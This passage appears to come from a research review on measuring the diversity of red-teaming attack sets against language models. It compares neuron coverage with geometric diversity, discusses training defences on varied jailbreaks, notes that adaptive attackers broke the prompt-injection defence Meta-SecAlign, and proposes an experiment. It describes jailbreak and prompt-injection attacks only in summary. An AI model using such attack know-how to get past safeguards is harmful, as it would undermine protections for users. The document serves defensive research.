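Researchers adapted code coverage to neural networks by counting the neurons that a set of inputs activates. Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared several versions of this neuron coverage with measures of how varied the inputs are. They used four image datasets and five networks, and clustered each network's mistakes as described above to estimate its number of faults, which ranged from 85 to 187. They drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and compared each set's scores with the number of faults it contained.

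Their best diversity measure, geometric diversity, represents every image as a list of features and calculates the squared volume that the lists span. If V is the matrix with one list per row, the measure is

G = det(VVᵀ)

The determinant is the product of the matrix's eigenvalues, so geometric diversity is related to the Vendi score, which uses the entropy of the eigenvalues of a comparable matrix. Geometric diversity is much stricter about duplicates, because one exact copy makes the determinant zero. Aghababaeyan and colleagues therefore had to remove copies before computing it.

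In four networks that classify digits, clothes and everyday objects, the geometric diversity of the inputs had a rank correlation of 0.25 to 0.39 with the number of faults at every sample size. The correlations for basic neuron coverage ranged from −0.22 to 0.29, and only two of the 20 were statistically significant. More elaborate versions of neuron coverage were also mostly unrelated to faults. Geometric diversity therefore did better than neuron coverage, but even a correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in rank.

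These figures may understate the value of diversity. All sets of a given size were drawn at random from one pool, so they probably had similar diversity. Attackers can differ far more, as AutoDojo and PIMiner do, and a score that ranks 60 similar sets poorly might still separate those two.

The figures could also be too high, because the diversity measure and the fault clusters both use features from the same network, VGG-16. A set whose images are spread out in that feature space will tend to include images from more clusters, whether or not the clusters correspond to real faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for one form of this problem by clustering all the test images, including those the network classified correctly. Sets that covered more of these general clusters did not contain more faults. That is reassuring, but the two measures still aren't independent. Red-teaming researchers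 would have the same problem if they used embeddings both to group failures and to compute the diversity score they tested against those groups.

In preliminary experiments, neither kind of measure correlated significantly with the network's error rate. This doesn't count against the measures, because a set of nearly identical images can produce a very high error rate while exposing only one fault.

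### Training a defence on varied attacks

An attack set can also be judged by what a model learns from it. The best evidence comes from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026), which breaks jailbreaks down into recurring skills. Damianakis and Psounis report that models trained on sets of the same size resisted unseen jailbreaks better when the sets covered more skills. Keeping the size fixed matters because a larger set might help simply by giving the model more training.

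This supports counting skills or techniques, but it doesn't show that a higher embedding distance or Vendi score would help. The benefit may also depend on what "unseen" means. A broader training set is more likely to share skills with a new attack that recombines familiar ones, but it could help much less against an attack built on a skill that nobody has catalogued. Damianakis and Psounis also cite the HarmBench study, in which adversarial training protected models least against attacks unlike those used in training.

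Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. Training on attacks from two templates left one model more vulnerable to another family of attacks, which shows that narrow data can do harm, but not that a varied set of the same size would have helped. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both try to train on varied attacks, which suggests that their researchers believe variety helps. But neither has published a comparison that isolates its effect, at least in the work that Damianakis and Psounis review.

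SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, is an apparent counterexample. It trains a model on only two simple types of attack, yet the model reportedly also resisted stronger attacks it hadn't seen. Attackers that adapted to the defence later broke its successor, Meta-SecAlign. A narrow training set can therefore look adequate only because the attacks used to test the model were too weak.

Some newer defences try not to depend on a collection of attacks. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) attributes the failure of earlier steering defences, which adjust a model's activations while it runs, to their static and limited training sets. Its method simulates the activations of a jailbroken model without using any known jailbreak strategy. Training against the suppressed refusal feature uses a similar idea. If such methods work well, varied attacks will matter less for building defences, but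 testers will still need them to check whether the defences hold.

Damianakis and Psounis haven't trained a defender on the attacks they collected, so it is still unknown whether the set with 22.9 techniques would produce a more robust model than the one with 14.9, or whether the Vendi score would predict robustness better than the technique count.

### Planted faults and unfamiliar targets

Known failures are ones that somebody has either planted or already found, and both kinds may be unrepresentative. Inozemtseva and Holmes cite earlier work in which faults planted by hand were harder to detect than real ones, while faults made by small automatic changes were a fairly good substitute. Chen and colleagues review two later studies that disagree about automatically made faults. One, with 357 real faults, found that test suites that caught more planted faults also tended to catch more real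 ones. The other, with 231, found little relationship once it held suite size fixed. Chen and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the statistical problems above, but the mixed results hardly justify assuming that planted faults are always good enough.

Undoing real repairs is one way to make planted faults more realistic. *FIXREVERTER* (2022) finds code that matches the pattern of a known bug fix and reverses it, which introduces the kind of bug that programmers really make. Liu and colleagues do much the same with regulations. A single repair is harder to isolate in a language model. Leaving the Welsh examples out of the library assistant's safety training, for example, might also weaken its behaviour in Irish, and the planted defect would then no longer correspond to one fix. Training a model to fail on a particular phrase would produce a more isolated defect, but it may be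 so artificial that attackers find it either at once or never.

A diversity score that tracks one model's failures may also fail to track another's. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) examined 33 jailbreak attacks on 20 open-weight models. An attack was more likely to transfer to a second model when the two models represented harmless prompts similarly and when the attack was strong on the first. The paper studied attacks rather than diversity scores, but its findings suggest that results from closely related models are weak evidence about a model built differently.

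Diversity scores are harder to validate on robust models because few attacks succeed. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, each attacker that Damianakis and Psounis tested broke only four to six of 97 scenarios, including the four that AutoPI's fixed starting text broke by itself. Outside those four, AutoPI's full search broke two scenarios and no other attacker broke more than one. Diversity scores mean little for sets that small, so researchers will mostly have to validate them on weaker models and hope that the results carry over.

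### An experiment that would settle more

A developer with a good record of past safety fixes could run a much stronger test than any of these:

1. Produce a version of a model without 60 of the fixes, and check that each fix, when restored alone, stops the failure it was meant to stop and leaves most others in place.
2. Run about 40 different attackers against that version, with the same number of attempts each and no information about the missing fixes.
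3. Confirm the successes by hand or with a strict program, draw equal samples from each attacker, and calculate diversity scores whose encoders and settings were public in advance.
4. Restore the fixes one at a time and replay the successes to see which fixes stop them. An attacker's recall is the share of the 60 fixes that stop at least one of its successes.

A study of 40 attackers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a true rank correlation of 0.43. The attackers would have to be substantially different methods, because 40 settings of one program would amount to far fewer than 40 independent samples. The analysis should also test whether a diversity score predicts recall any better than the raw number of successes does, because otherwise there is little reason to calculate it.

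Following Chen and colleagues, the developer could also pool all the successes, use each score to choose 100 of them, and count the distinct failures in each selection. Suppose ten common failures account for 90% of the pool in equal shares, and 50 rare ones account for the other 10%. A random 100 successes would contain all ten common failures but only about nine of the rare ones, or 19 of the 60. A score that raised this to 22 would hardly be worth using, but one that raised it to 45 would save testers a lot of reading. This test needs far fewer attackers and matches a decision that testers face.

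As a separate check, the developer could train copies of the model on equally large sets chosen by different scores, then attack the copies with methods that weren't used to build the pool. Repeating the whole experiment on a few models from different families would show whether the same score performs best each time.

The 60 fixes would still leave out failures that nobody had noticed. To find some of those, the developer could store the attackers' successes for a year and replay them against each new fix. If a later fix stops a stored success, that success was evidence of a failure that nobody had listed when the attacker found it. The developer could then check whether the sets containing such successes had received higher diversity scores a year earlier.
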